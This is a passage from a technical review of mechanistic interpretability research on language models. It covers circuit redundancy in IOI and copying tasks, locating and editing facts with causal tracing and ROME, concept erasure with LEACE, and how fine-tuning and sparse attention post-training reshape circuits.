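Chen and colleagues call these overlaps close to chance, but the IOI overlap is somewhat above it. Their graph of the model has about 32,500 edges, so two random sets the sizes of A and B would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. A and B share twice as many despite the penalty. Without the penalty, two runs from different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%.

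The team repeated the search 20 times. With the penalty, the IOI circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core. But each extra run can only shrink the set of shared edges, and 20 random sets of about 929 edges would almost certainly have none in common.

Those 11 edges alone reach over 90% accuracy when everything else is set to zero. An overlap percentage counts every edge equally, so it can be tiny even when the shared edges account for most of the accuracy.

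### What happens to B when A is gone

The model picks the right name only 46.2% of the time without A's edges and 45.8% without B's, both slightly worse than guessing. This suggests that B is not an independent way of doing the task. If it were, the model should still do the task well without A's edges, since 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges would remain.

One explanation is that the 96 shared edges are essential, and deleting A deletes them too. Another is that B works only when the rest of the model is at zero, as it is when B runs alone. The model without A still contains some 30,000 edges that belong to neither circuit. Suppose, ignoring the shared edges, that A and B each add 3 to the logit difference and everything else subtracts 4. The full model then scores 2 and each circuit alone scores 3, so all three give the right name. Without A, the model scores 3 − 4 = −1 and gives the wrong name.

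On either explanation, B can't take over from A in the intact model. The experiments lend some support to the first explanation. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using three edges that their circuits tended to share, it found no IOI circuit with accuracy above 80%. Putting the 96 shared edges back into the model after removing A would be a more direct test.

The low scores are also hard to reconcile with the claim that A and B are both complete. If A includes everything that can produce the behaviour, B is not an alternative to A in the intact model.

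### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 shared edges for the smallest set that still worked. They found three edges that form a single path, from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of attention head 10.7, and from that head to the output. With everything outside this path set to zero, the model gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right.

Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers. In the intact model it usually pushes down the correct name, so its place at the centre of a circuit for the task is surprising. The zeros may explain this. An attention head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies. Here only the values receive any input, so the head should attend equally to every token. "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so a head that pushes down every name in the prompt will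 push "John" down more, leaving "Mary" ahead.

This is an inference from the list of edges, and measuring the head's attention during the masked run would confirm or refute it. If it is right, the three-edge circuit solves the task by a method that the intact model doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues also found that, in the otherwise complete model, removing any one of the three edges lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. They take this to mean that no single edge is indispensable. But the pattern is hard to explain as redundancy along this path. The edges lie in sequence, so removing one already breaks the path, and removing a second should do little more harm unless the edges also have other functions.

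The three edges also matter less when the task is split by prompt form. In IOI prompts, the repeated name is either the first or the second of the pair. For each form separately, the search found accurate circuits that used none of the three edges. Some of the apparent variety may therefore come from treating two tasks as one. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues likewise found that IOI circuits for individual prompts fall into families by template.

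### Do the alternatives exist outside the search?

Chen and colleagues claim that these circuits are active in normal operation. Their main evidence comes from running each circuit with the other edges set to zero, a state the intact model may never be in.

Their own comparisons suggest that the method contributes a good deal to the differences between circuits. They ran ACDC repeatedly with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. When ACDC replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, 174 of the 608 edges found in any run appeared in every run (29%). When it replaced them with zeros, 302 of 6,951 did (4%).

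How much the circuits overlap also depends on what they have to reproduce. When EdgePruning had to match the full model's probabilities for every token, the two least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 34%. When it only had to choose the correct name out of two, the lowest overlap was 6.4%. Many sets of edges can meet this weaker requirement, but fewer can also reproduce the model's confidence and its other predictions.

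Learning a mask is itself a kind of training, because it fits about 32,500 on-off choices to the task. A useful control would be to run the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights. If the search found accurate circuits there too, finding them in the trained model would be weak evidence of what training had produced. Bayat Makou and colleagues and the animacy study described below both include comparisons with random edges. These show that an arbitrary set of edges of the same size is not enough to perform the task, but they don't show how good a circuit the search could find in an untrained network.

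### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove that two circuits with little overlap can both preserve all of a model's predictions. In the proof, they treat the network as a sum of contributions from its edges, leave out normalisation, and assume that each edge affects the logits linearly.

The theorem depends mostly on two further assumptions. The first is that there are two sets of edges with little overlap whose total contributions nearly match. The second is that pruning changes no logit by more than δ, where δ is less than half the top answer's lead over the runner-up. If the top answer leads by 2 and no logit moves by more than 0.9, the lead is still at least 0.2 and the prediction stays the same. The theorem therefore describes what follows if such circuits exist.

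The proof uses a counting argument meant to show that different circuits can have the same effect. It treats a model with L layers of H heads as having L(H + 1) contributions, each of which a circuit can keep or drop. GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 contributions, which gives 2¹⁵⁶, or about 9 × 10⁴⁶, possible circuits. If we round each circuit's effect on the test prompts, and there are more circuits than possible rounded results, at least two circuits must have the same result.

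But the number of possible results grows exponentially with the number of prompts. With one number per prompt, rounded to ten levels, 47 prompts allow 10⁴⁷ results, which is more than the number of circuits. Dividing the model into more edges would increase the number of circuits, but enough prompts would still allow more results than circuits. Also, two circuits that give the same result may not match the full model.

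Better evidence that more than one circuit can explain the same behaviour comes from networks small enough to search exhaustively. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues enumerated the candidate explanations in small MLPs trained on Boolean functions and found several circuits with no errors. They also found that the number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size.

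### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shares an author with *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, and the two papers' results are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in five Pythia models. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten filler words and the same five words again, and should then produce the target. The researchers used four conditions that drew words from different bands of frequency in the training data, and a control condition that followed natural frequencies. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples of prompts for each condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

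The circuits varied widely. Two circuits from the same band overlapped by 79% on average in the smallest model and by only 39% in the largest. Circuits from different bands overlapped by 1 to 3 percentage points less. Anyone who compared only the edges might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

Functional tests did not reliably support that. A circuit was about as accurate on prompts from another sample of its band as on prompts from its own sample, with a ratio of 0.99 to 1.02 between the two accuracies. The researchers also took the edges that ACDC had selected for only one condition and added them to the edges common to all five. The added edges helped on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own, and 87% to 93% of them appeared in only one of the three samples.

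The edges common to all five conditions were not enough by themselves, reaching only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b. But edges selected in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models. A strict intersection can leave out a necessary step when several edges are interchangeable and each search chose a different one. This is another reason not to conclude from the shrinking intersection of Chen's 20 circuits that they share no mechanism.

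In Pythia-1.4b, the part common to all conditions included all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head. So the heads and their roles were more stable than the edges between them.

To check whether these tests could detect two real mechanisms, the team trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the same procedure then detected differences in both structure and function. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those for copying. None of the tests could detect differences between token positions or between features within a component.

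The method used to score a circuit can hide all of this. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, including edges that the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4b, scoring the common edges this way raised their accuracy by 85 percentage points.

### Removing the circuit and searching again

A more direct way to look for a second circuit is to delete the first and repeat the search. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this for animacy, the distinction between living agents and things. A model should predict a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" and a thing or event after "The bridge was flooded by the". They measured the difference by taking the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people and subtracting the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things.

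They ranked edges with EAP-IG and tested circuits by copying their activations from a run on the first kind of prompt into a run on the second. Faithfulness is the share of the difference between the two prompts that the circuit restores, so 0 means it has no effect and 1 means it restores the full difference. The table gives the faithfulness of the circuit they selected, of the model without its 20 top-ranked edges, and of the best circuit that a second search found.

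| Model | Selected circuit | Model without the top 20 edges | Second search, top 20 edges barred | Second search, whole circuit barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.862 | 0.014 | 0.024 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.033 | below 0.001 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.879 | 0.056 | 0.056 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.856 | 0.015 | 0.016 | below 0.001 |

In the first ablation, removing just 20 of the many thousands of edges destroyed the behaviour. None of the other sets of 20 that the researchers tried lowered faithfulness below 0.58.

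The second search adds less than it seems to. The largest circuit it could return was the whole model without the barred edges, and the ablation had already shown that this circuit scores close to zero. A smaller circuit could score higher only if some of the remaining edges had been lowering the score.

The barred edges may also include an early one that several routes share. The connection from the embeddings to the first MLP layer was among the most important, and information about the verb is available there. If several routes through the later layers start from this connection, deleting it disables them all. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a second circuit that is separate from start to finish, but weak evidence about redundancy in later layers. Barring only the later edges would test for that redundancy. Punzo and colleagues say the search could have missed a more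 diffuse backup, or one that suits a different objective.

This result conflicts less with the IOI experiments than it seems to. When Chen and colleagues let the second search reuse edges with a penalty, it found another circuit. When they barred just three edges, the search failed on the task as a whole. Removing the copying circuits in Pythia was just as damaging and left accuracy at zero in 69 of 75 cases. None of the three studies found two circuits in a language model that each still worked when the other was completely removed.

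### Noise in the search itself

Searches on three different samples of prompts returned animacy circuits that overlapped by 80% to 100%. But EAP-IG always ranks edges the same way for the same prompts, and it doesn't search for alternatives. The high overlap therefore shows that the ranking is reliable, but it doesn't show whether other edges would work as well.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate. A search computes an average importance score Ŝ(e) for each edge e from a sample of prompts, then applies a selection rule 𝒜 with settings Λ, such as a sparsity threshold:

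C = 𝒜({Ŝ(e)}, Λ)

The circuit C therefore depends on the prompts, method and settings as well as the model. Researchers seldom report how much the circuit would change if they sampled again.

Edges near the cutoff can easily change rank from one sample of prompts to another. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.055 and 0.050, and each edge's effect has a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts. Over 100 prompts, the standard error of each average is 0.01. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge will outrank the stronger one in more than a third of samples. When hundreds of edges score near the cutoff, two searches can return quite different circuits even if nothing in the network is redundant.

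Running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select removes some of this noise. For the copying circuits, this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Repeated runs are also needed to conclude that further training has made a circuit smaller, because two searches of an unchanged model can give different results.

### When "the circuit for X" is justified

The phrase "the circuit for X" implies that the circuit is the only one and that it covers all of X. The second claim fails more often. The animacy circuits that Punzo and colleagues found worked on the prompts used to find them, and partly on related ones. With new sentences and named people or things as the answers, the circuits' accuracy was between 5% and 52%, while the full models reached 84% to 94%. The researchers therefore decline to call what they found *the* circuit for animacy. IOI may need to be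 split into at least two tasks before either has its own circuit.

To support the claim that they have found the circuit behind a behaviour, researchers should search several times with different prompts and seeds, and at least once with a penalty for reusing components from earlier searches. The circuit should match the model's full output when the components outside it are given realistic activations instead of zeros. If the searches keep finding the same core, and removing it destroys the behaviour while removing other sets of the same size does not, researchers can reasonably call it the circuit for that behaviour on that kind of prompt.

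The copying mechanism in Pythia comes closest to being "the circuit" behind a behaviour, though nobody has reported trying the penalty on it. Even there, "the circuit" describes the heads and what they do better than it describes any particular list of edges. A circuit found by one search on one set of prompts is more accurately called "a circuit".

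## Locating facts and concepts, then editing, erasing or fine-tuning them

If a model stores a fact in a particular place, changing the weights there should change the fact. Many researchers have therefore tested such claims by editing those weights, and have taken a successful edit as confirmation. Redundancy makes this test less reliable, because a strong enough edit can outweigh the original fact without changing any of the parts that supply it. Deleting a fact or concept is harder than overriding it, because every usable copy must be removed.

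### Tracing a fact through the layers

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) located facts with causal tracing, a form of denoising that runs the model three times. The first run uses a normal prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The second adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer identify the subject. The third repeats the noisy run but copies in the activations from the first run at one token position and a few neighbouring layers.

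The more these activations restore the probability of the right answer, the more information about the fact they carry. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the noisy one. If copying in one set of activations raised it to 0.462, that would restore half of the difference.

Causal tracing pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Because it is a denoising method, it can find both components that feed an OR gate. But it measures the information activations carry when the model runs, and an MLP layer's clean output depends on everything earlier layers have added. A large effect therefore doesn't show that the layer's own weights store the fact.

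### Writing a new fact into one layer

Meng and colleagues then tested the traced locations with an editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing). An MLP layer ends with a weight matrix W, which turns the layer's neuron activations into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a memory in which an input, the key k, retrieves an output, the value v = Wk.

Suppose we want a model to place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. The key k\* is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the university's name. ROME uses gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model answer "Sweden" when the layer outputs it. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, it then adds a matrix Δ to the weights so that (W + Δ)k\* ≈ v\*. The simplest matrix that does this is

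Δ = (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀk\*).

This matrix has rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. For any other key k, it changes the output by (v\* − Wk\*) times (k\*·k)/(k\*·k\*). If k\* = (1, 0), the edit has no effect on the key (0, 1), but the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. An edit about one university can therefore affect others with similar keys. ROME reduces this leakage by accounting for how the keys of many other subjects vary.

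Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 edits on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning made GPT-J give the new answer every time, but it also spoiled the answers to nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects. ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases and mostly left other subjects alone. They worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model stores facts there.

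A fact that ROME has written into a model has a known location. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of the change to identify which layer was edited. Facts learned in ordinary training can't be located this way, because training adjusts all layers at once.

### Why the traced layer is a poor guide for editing

The agreement Meng and colleagues reported was between averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked it one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Edits to this model are usually made in layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If location mattered for editing, each fact should be easiest to change in the layers where tracing found it.

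An edit's success is the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In a statistical model of edit success, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

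Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from edits failing at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship when they scored edits on paraphrases or similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or a different dataset.

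They also tried other kinds of edit, such as making the model more or less likely to give the true answer, and three other editing methods. Across these, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Layer choice left about 41% of the variance unexplained on average, so a ceiling can't account for tracing's small contribution. The clearest positive relationship came from an artificial problem in which the edit had to produce the true answer despite noise in the subject, as in tracing. Even there, it was better to ignore the tracing result and always edit an early or middle layer.

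Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." ROME relies on the observation that any linear map can act as a memory, so unsurprisingly it can write to many layers. Suppose the original parts of the network together put "Spain" 8 logits ahead of "Sweden". An edit at an unrelated layer that adds 12 to "Sweden" changes the answer but leaves everything that supported "Spain" in place.

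This flexibility is different from redundancy, because a layer that could hold a fact may hold no copy of it now. The experiment in lowering the true answer's probability doesn't establish how many copies exist either, because an edit can lower that probability by adding something that suppresses the answer, without deleting anything.

The experiments show that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact, but they don't show that causal tracing is wrong about which activations carry a fact. They used short English prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters.

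### Separate sets of neurons for the same fact

Other researchers have looked for facts in single neurons. In 2022, Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for MLP neurons that strongly affect the probability of a fact's answer. They found these neurons by averaging the gradient of the answer's probability over several activation levels, as EAP-IG does for edges.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) calls the claim that such neurons store knowledge ambitious. Geva and colleagues had earlier found that MLP neurons respond to shallow patterns in the text, such as periods of time ending in the letter "a". A neuron that raises the probability of "Ottawa" might likewise respond to a pattern in the prompt that often precedes the word.

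If we accept the term "knowledge neurons", a fact may have several sets of them that can replace one another. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, call these degenerate knowledge neurons. (This team is unrelated to the two led by other Chens in earlier sections.) The sets act like inputs to an OR gate, where any one is enough. In the paper's illustration of a fact with ten knowledge neurons, suppressing only neurons 1 and 2, or only neurons 3, 4 and 5, has little effect, but suppressing all five makes the answer much less likely.

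Formally, a set of neurons is degenerate if suppressing any part of it lowers the answer's probability by at most T_low, while suppressing all of it lowers the probability by more than T_high. Checking every subset would take too long, so the researchers searched only for pairs. They kept the neurons that barely lowered the probability when suppressed alone, then tested these two at a time. They found such pairs in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT and in ordinary BERT and GPT-2, so the pairs aren't simply separate copies for separate languages.

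Chen and colleagues distinguish this from plain redundancy because the neurons only partly overlap in function. One neuron may also help with a second fact, and its partner with a third. Deleting either would then leave the first fact intact but damage another, so simplifying a network by removing apparent duplicates can damage other knowledge.

In a follow-up, *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) allowed sets of any size. They defined the distance between neurons in neighbouring layers as 1/|w|, where w is the weight connecting them, so strongly connected neurons count as close. They then grouped neurons that stayed together over a wide range of distance thresholds, and kept the groups that could produce the answer when active.

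The table gives the average fall in the answer's probability in GPT-2, relative to its original value. "Some groups" is the average over all ways of suppressing at least one group but not all.

| Method of finding groups | Some groups suppressed | All groups suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair search | −0.8% | 0.9% |
| K-means clustering | 34.4% | 38.9% |
| New method | 9.3% | 55.6% |

A negative value means that the answer became more likely. The new method's groups fit the definition of degeneracy much better than the others. In the first row, suppressing both members of the original pairs hardly changed the answer. This counts against those pairs, even though the follow-up used a different set of facts, because suppressing both members of a degenerate pair should by definition affect the answer.

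The large fall at the end could also come from measuring probability instead of logits. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the right one leads by 6 logits, and three groups each contribute 2 of these. This is an ADDER, in which no group replaces another. Suppressing the groups one after another lowers the lead to 4, 2 and then 0, and the probability of the right answer falls from 99.8% to 98.2%, 88.1% and then 50%. Relative to the starting probability, the total fall is about 2% after the first step, 12% after the second and 50% after the third, which looks much like degeneracy.

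This explanation works only if the model initially assigns the right answer a high probability. If that probability starts low, removing the first group causes most of the drop. Reporting the results in logits would separate the two cases, because equal contributions would then produce equal drops.

Chen and colleagues also argue that degenerate neurons are useful to the model. Suppressing them made GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B more sensitive to typing errors in the question. When training changed only these MLP neurons, the models could learn new facts without forgetting old ones.

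Their evidence from fact-checking is weaker. In the first study, using the neurons' activity to judge statements raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by up to 167,150%, but only because the comparison method scored 0.0004. In the follow-up, using degenerate neurons gave a score of 0.508 for GPT-2, compared with 0.500 for ordinary knowledge neurons.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

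A concept such as grammatical number applies to many inputs, so researchers usually look for its direction in the activations and remove it by subtracting the part of each activation vector that lies along that direction.

Suppose an activation has two components, x₁ and x₂, that both encode grammatical number. Each averages +1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular nouns, so the two are correlated. Each also has its own normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The table shows how well the best linear classifier can still tell plural from singular after different removals.

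| Direction removed | What is left | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | x₁ and x₂ | 87% |
| (1, 0) | x₂ | 69% |
| (4, 1) | x₁ − 4x₂ | 65% |
| (1, 1) | x₁ − x₂ | 50% |

Someone who knows only about x₁ might remove (1, 0), and the concept would survive in x₂. Training a classifier on both numbers is a better start. The best classifier uses 4x₁ + x₂, because x₁ has a quarter of the variance of x₂ and so gets four times the weight. Removing the classifier's direction doesn't erase the concept either, because the remaining component, x₁ − 4x₂, still averages −3 for plural nouns and +3 for singular ones.

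In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed solving this by repeating the procedure. They train a linear classifier, remove its direction, train a new classifier on what is left, and continue until no classifier does better than guessing. This method, called iterative nullspace projection, works, but each round also removes anything else the direction carries, and in the example the second round would leave nothing.

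LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one step. It uses the fact that a linear classifier has nothing to learn from if both classes have the same average activation. In the example, the averages differ along (1, 1), so LEACE subtracts the same amount, (4x₁ + x₂)/5, from both numbers. This gives

((x₁ − x₂)/5, 4(x₂ − x₁)/5),

which averages zero for plural and singular nouns alike. Removing the direction (1, 1) outright would also make the averages equal, but LEACE chooses the amount so that the activations change as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. Here that change is 3.6, compared with 4.5 for outright removal.

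The difference between two averages is a single vector, even if hundreds of neurons hold copies of the concept. Removing one direction, if it is the right one, is therefore always enough to keep linear classifiers from detecting a two-valued concept at one point in the network. So the number of rounds the older method takes is not a count of the copies.

### What a linear guarantee leaves open

Belrose and colleagues prove that after LEACE, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that doesn't use the activations. The proof covers convex loss functions, including the usual ones for training classifiers. It doesn't cover accuracy or non-linear ways of reading the activations.

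Suppose that after erasure, one number in the activation is always 0 for singular nouns. For plural nouns, it is 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so a standard linear classifier trained on this number would be useless. But a fixed rule that labels a noun plural whenever the number exceeds 0.5 would be right 87.5% of the time if both kinds of noun were equally common. A single ReLU neuron could make the same distinction, since its output would be positive only for plural nouns. The next MLP layer could therefore restore a concept that a linear probe can no longer detect.

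Later layers can also recover the concept from elsewhere. If someone erases grammatical number from the activations at one token, an attention head may copy it from a neighbouring token. Belrose and colleagues address this by erasing the concept at every layer in turn. The guarantee also applies only to the data used to calculate the averages, so the two classes may differ again on other kinds of text.

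Erasure can remove too much as well. If most of the plural nouns in the data are animals, the difference between the plural and singular averages points partly towards "animal", and removing it damages both concepts. A drop in performance after erasure therefore doesn't show which concept the model was using.

### What fine-tuning does to existing circuits

If a skill resides in a circuit, fine-tuning the model on that skill should mainly strengthen that circuit. Early evidence supported this. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues studied how models track which object is where and concluded that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms.

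In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that such studies used tasks the models could already do. They instead fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and two larger models on five kinds of mathematical problem, such as addition and finding the least common multiple, that the models initially got wrong. At each stage of training, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit containing 5% of the edges.

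The circuits kept most of their nodes, but many of their edges changed. From one stage to the next, the share of edges that changed was two to three times the share of nodes that changed. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and edges changed mostly in the middle layers. The changes became smaller as training went on.

The method itself produces some of the contrast between nodes and edges. A node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, so a head could replace nine of its ten connections and still count as unchanged. Edges near the cutoff also change between searches of the same model. Even so, the result fits Bayat Makou and colleagues' finding that heads in copying circuits were more stable than the connections between them.

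The circuits reproduced most of the models' behaviour even before fine-tuning, with faithfulness of 77.5% for addition and subtraction and over 80% for most other tasks. The models' answers were mostly wrong at that stage, and a faithful circuit reproduces mistakes too, so these scores can't mean that the models already had a circuit for doing arithmetic.

Wang and colleagues gave larger low-rank adapters to the layers where they had measured the most changed edges. This raised accuracy by 2.46% on average over standard adapters with a similar number of weights. The changes in edges are therefore somewhat useful for locating where learning takes place, but measuring them requires a first round of fine-tuning.

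### Reinforcement learning and more evenly spread activity

Training can also affect how widely a computation is spread. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, before and after further training with rewards or preferences. The researchers used gradients to estimate the importance of every edge while the models solved mathematical problems that both members of a pair answered correctly.

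They report that reinforcement learning made the edges more important on average and spread that importance over more of them. In DeepSeek-Math, average importance on one set of problems rose by about 7% when they analysed each answer only up to half the average length. Kurtosis, which measures how far a few edges stand out from the rest, fell from 303 to 189. The pair trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed comparisons between answers, did not show the same consistent pattern.

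Zhang and colleagues describe the result as more redundant and flexible information flow. The rise in average importance is less consistent than this suggests. On a second set of problems, it fell slightly for DeepSeek-Math in three of the four settings they tried. The more even spread is better supported, but it isn't evidence of redundancy by itself, because a hundred edges could each make a small but necessary contribution.

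The gradient-based method would also tend to overlook real backups, because gradients miss the inputs to a saturated OR gate. If reinforcement learning created many such gates, the measured importance could fall. Removing edges one at a time and in groups, before and after the training, would show whether the model had become more robust to losing them.

### Locations that go out of date

Many methods of further training first locate the components responsible for a task, then train only those. This assumes that the same components will still matter after training. *Navigating by Old Maps*, by the team that studied AND and OR gates, tested this assumption on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

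The researchers treated each weight matrix as a component and followed the circuits through ten epochs of fine-tuning. They measured how far a circuit had moved by adding up the changes in its edges' effects. Circuits moved even when the training examples were ones the model already answered correctly. Attention components moved more than MLP components, and circuits for tasks that depend on patterns in the text, such as induction, moved more than those for factual tasks.

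Some of this movement may be noise. For arithmetic, the researchers measured edge effects on two random samples of the data, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.45 for attention components and 0.66 for MLP components. If measurements of one model differ this much between samples, measurements before and after training will differ too, and more so for attention. Comparing the movement with the distance between measurements of an unchanged model on two samples would show how much of it is noise.

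The training results don't depend on this measure. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic while also training it to keep its performance on a general science test. They updated all components, only the 800 selected by a circuit search, or 800 chosen at random with the same balance of attention and MLP. Training 800 components gave better accuracy than training all of them, but the selected ones had no substantial advantage over the random ones. As the number of trained components varied from 500 to 4,000, arithmetic accuracy stayed within 0.71–0.76 for selected components and 0.72–0.75 for random ones.

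They argue that knowledge-based tasks are an exception, because MLP circuits move less and old locations stay useful for longer. They tested this by making a model forget dangerous biological knowledge. Training the located components gave a forgetting score of 0.736, compared with 0.716 for random components, and kept slightly more of the model's other abilities (0.457 compared with 0.441). These small differences are weak evidence for an exception. Together with Hase's results on editing, they suggest that knowing the location beforehand helps only modestly, even for facts.

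Using the circuit found after fine-tuning worked much better for arithmetic. This result supports the idea that the old locations had gone out of date, but the method isn't practical because one has to fine-tune the model first to learn which parts to fine-tune.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict the later locations instead. They briefly train a copy of the model on 1% of the data, at 1% of the normal learning rate, to see in which direction the weights start to move. Then they extrapolate. If Δθ is the small change in the weights, K is the number of such steps to look ahead, and S(θ) is how quickly a component's effect on the output changes with the weights, the predicted effect is

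current effect + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ.

For example, suppose a neuron has an effect of 0.10 now. If its effect grows by 0.02 per step at the start and by 0.01 per step ten steps later, the prediction is 0.10 + 0.015 × 10 = 0.25. The right value of K isn't known in advance, so the method averages over ten values.

Chen and colleagues report that this guides the fine-tuning of Mistral-7B better than earlier ways of locating components, and that it also works on models with 13 and 30 billion parameters. All three also worked on *Navigating by Old Maps*, so other researchers still need to test both the claim that old locations mislead and the proposed remedy.

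Another way to deal with moving circuits is circuit-tuning, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2025. It alternates between finding the subgraph that matters for a task and updating the weights in it. Nodes outside the subgraph are redundant in the sense that the model can learn the task without changing them.

That sense of redundancy differs from the one behind ablation. A component may need no further training and still be essential when the model runs, because the trained components rely on its output. The success of random selection in *Navigating by Old Maps* suggests redundancy in training, since many different groups of components seem able to learn the same task while the rest stay fixed. This result is not evidence that the model could work without the fixed components.

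## Further training that concentrates a model's computation

As a side effect, ordinary fine-tuning changes which connections a model relies on. Two methods do so deliberately. Sparse attention post-training trains a whole model to pass information between fewer pairs of tokens, and Circuit Condensation trains a model to perform one chosen behaviour through fewer edges. Both try to keep the model's outputs the same, so they directly test whether further training can produce a simpler network that we can still use to learn about the original.

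### Penalising links between tokens

In an ordinary transformer, an attention head gives at least a little weight to every token it can read. The weights come from a function called softmax, which keeps them above zero and makes them add up to one. A penalty on these weights would shrink many of them but remove none. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, therefore gave every link between two tokens a gate. The gate that lets token i read token j opens with probability

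1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = qᵢ · kⱼ.

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key vectors that the head already uses to compute its attention weights. The gate opens half the time at s = 0 and less than 1% of the time at s = −5. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. The other weights keep their values, so they no longer have to add up to one, and a head can pass on nothing.

Adding up the gates' probabilities gives the expected number of open links. Training makes this number as small as possible while keeping the loss at or below a target τ. It does so by working with the quantity

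expected open links + λ(loss − τ).

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this quantity and the multiplier λ to raise it. At each step, λ changes by a small multiple of (loss − τ). For GPT-2, with a target of 3.50 and a multiple of 0.1, a loss of 3.55 raises λ by 0.005, so the next steps emphasize prediction more. A loss of 3.45 lowers λ by the same amount and shifts the emphasis toward closing links. Because λ adjusts during training, nobody has to choose the penalty's strength in advance. When one model's loss jumped after about 100,000 steps, the pressure to close links eased automatically until the model had recovered.

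Draye and colleagues applied the method to two models.

| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | All | Low-rank adapters |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. A rise in loss from 3.48 to 3.50 increases perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 2%, and the rise for OLMo increases it by about 4%. OLMo also stayed close to its original scores on a range of benchmarks. Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo on a single H100 processor.

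The percentages of active links exaggerate the change. In the original models every link counts as active, because softmax never gives a weight of zero. Heads in the later layers of GPT-2 also put much of their attention on the first token of the text, probably because their weights must add up to one even when they have little to contribute. In the sparse GPT-2 this pattern almost disappears from layer 5 onwards. Part of what the training removed was therefore attention that did little, rather than spare copies of something useful.

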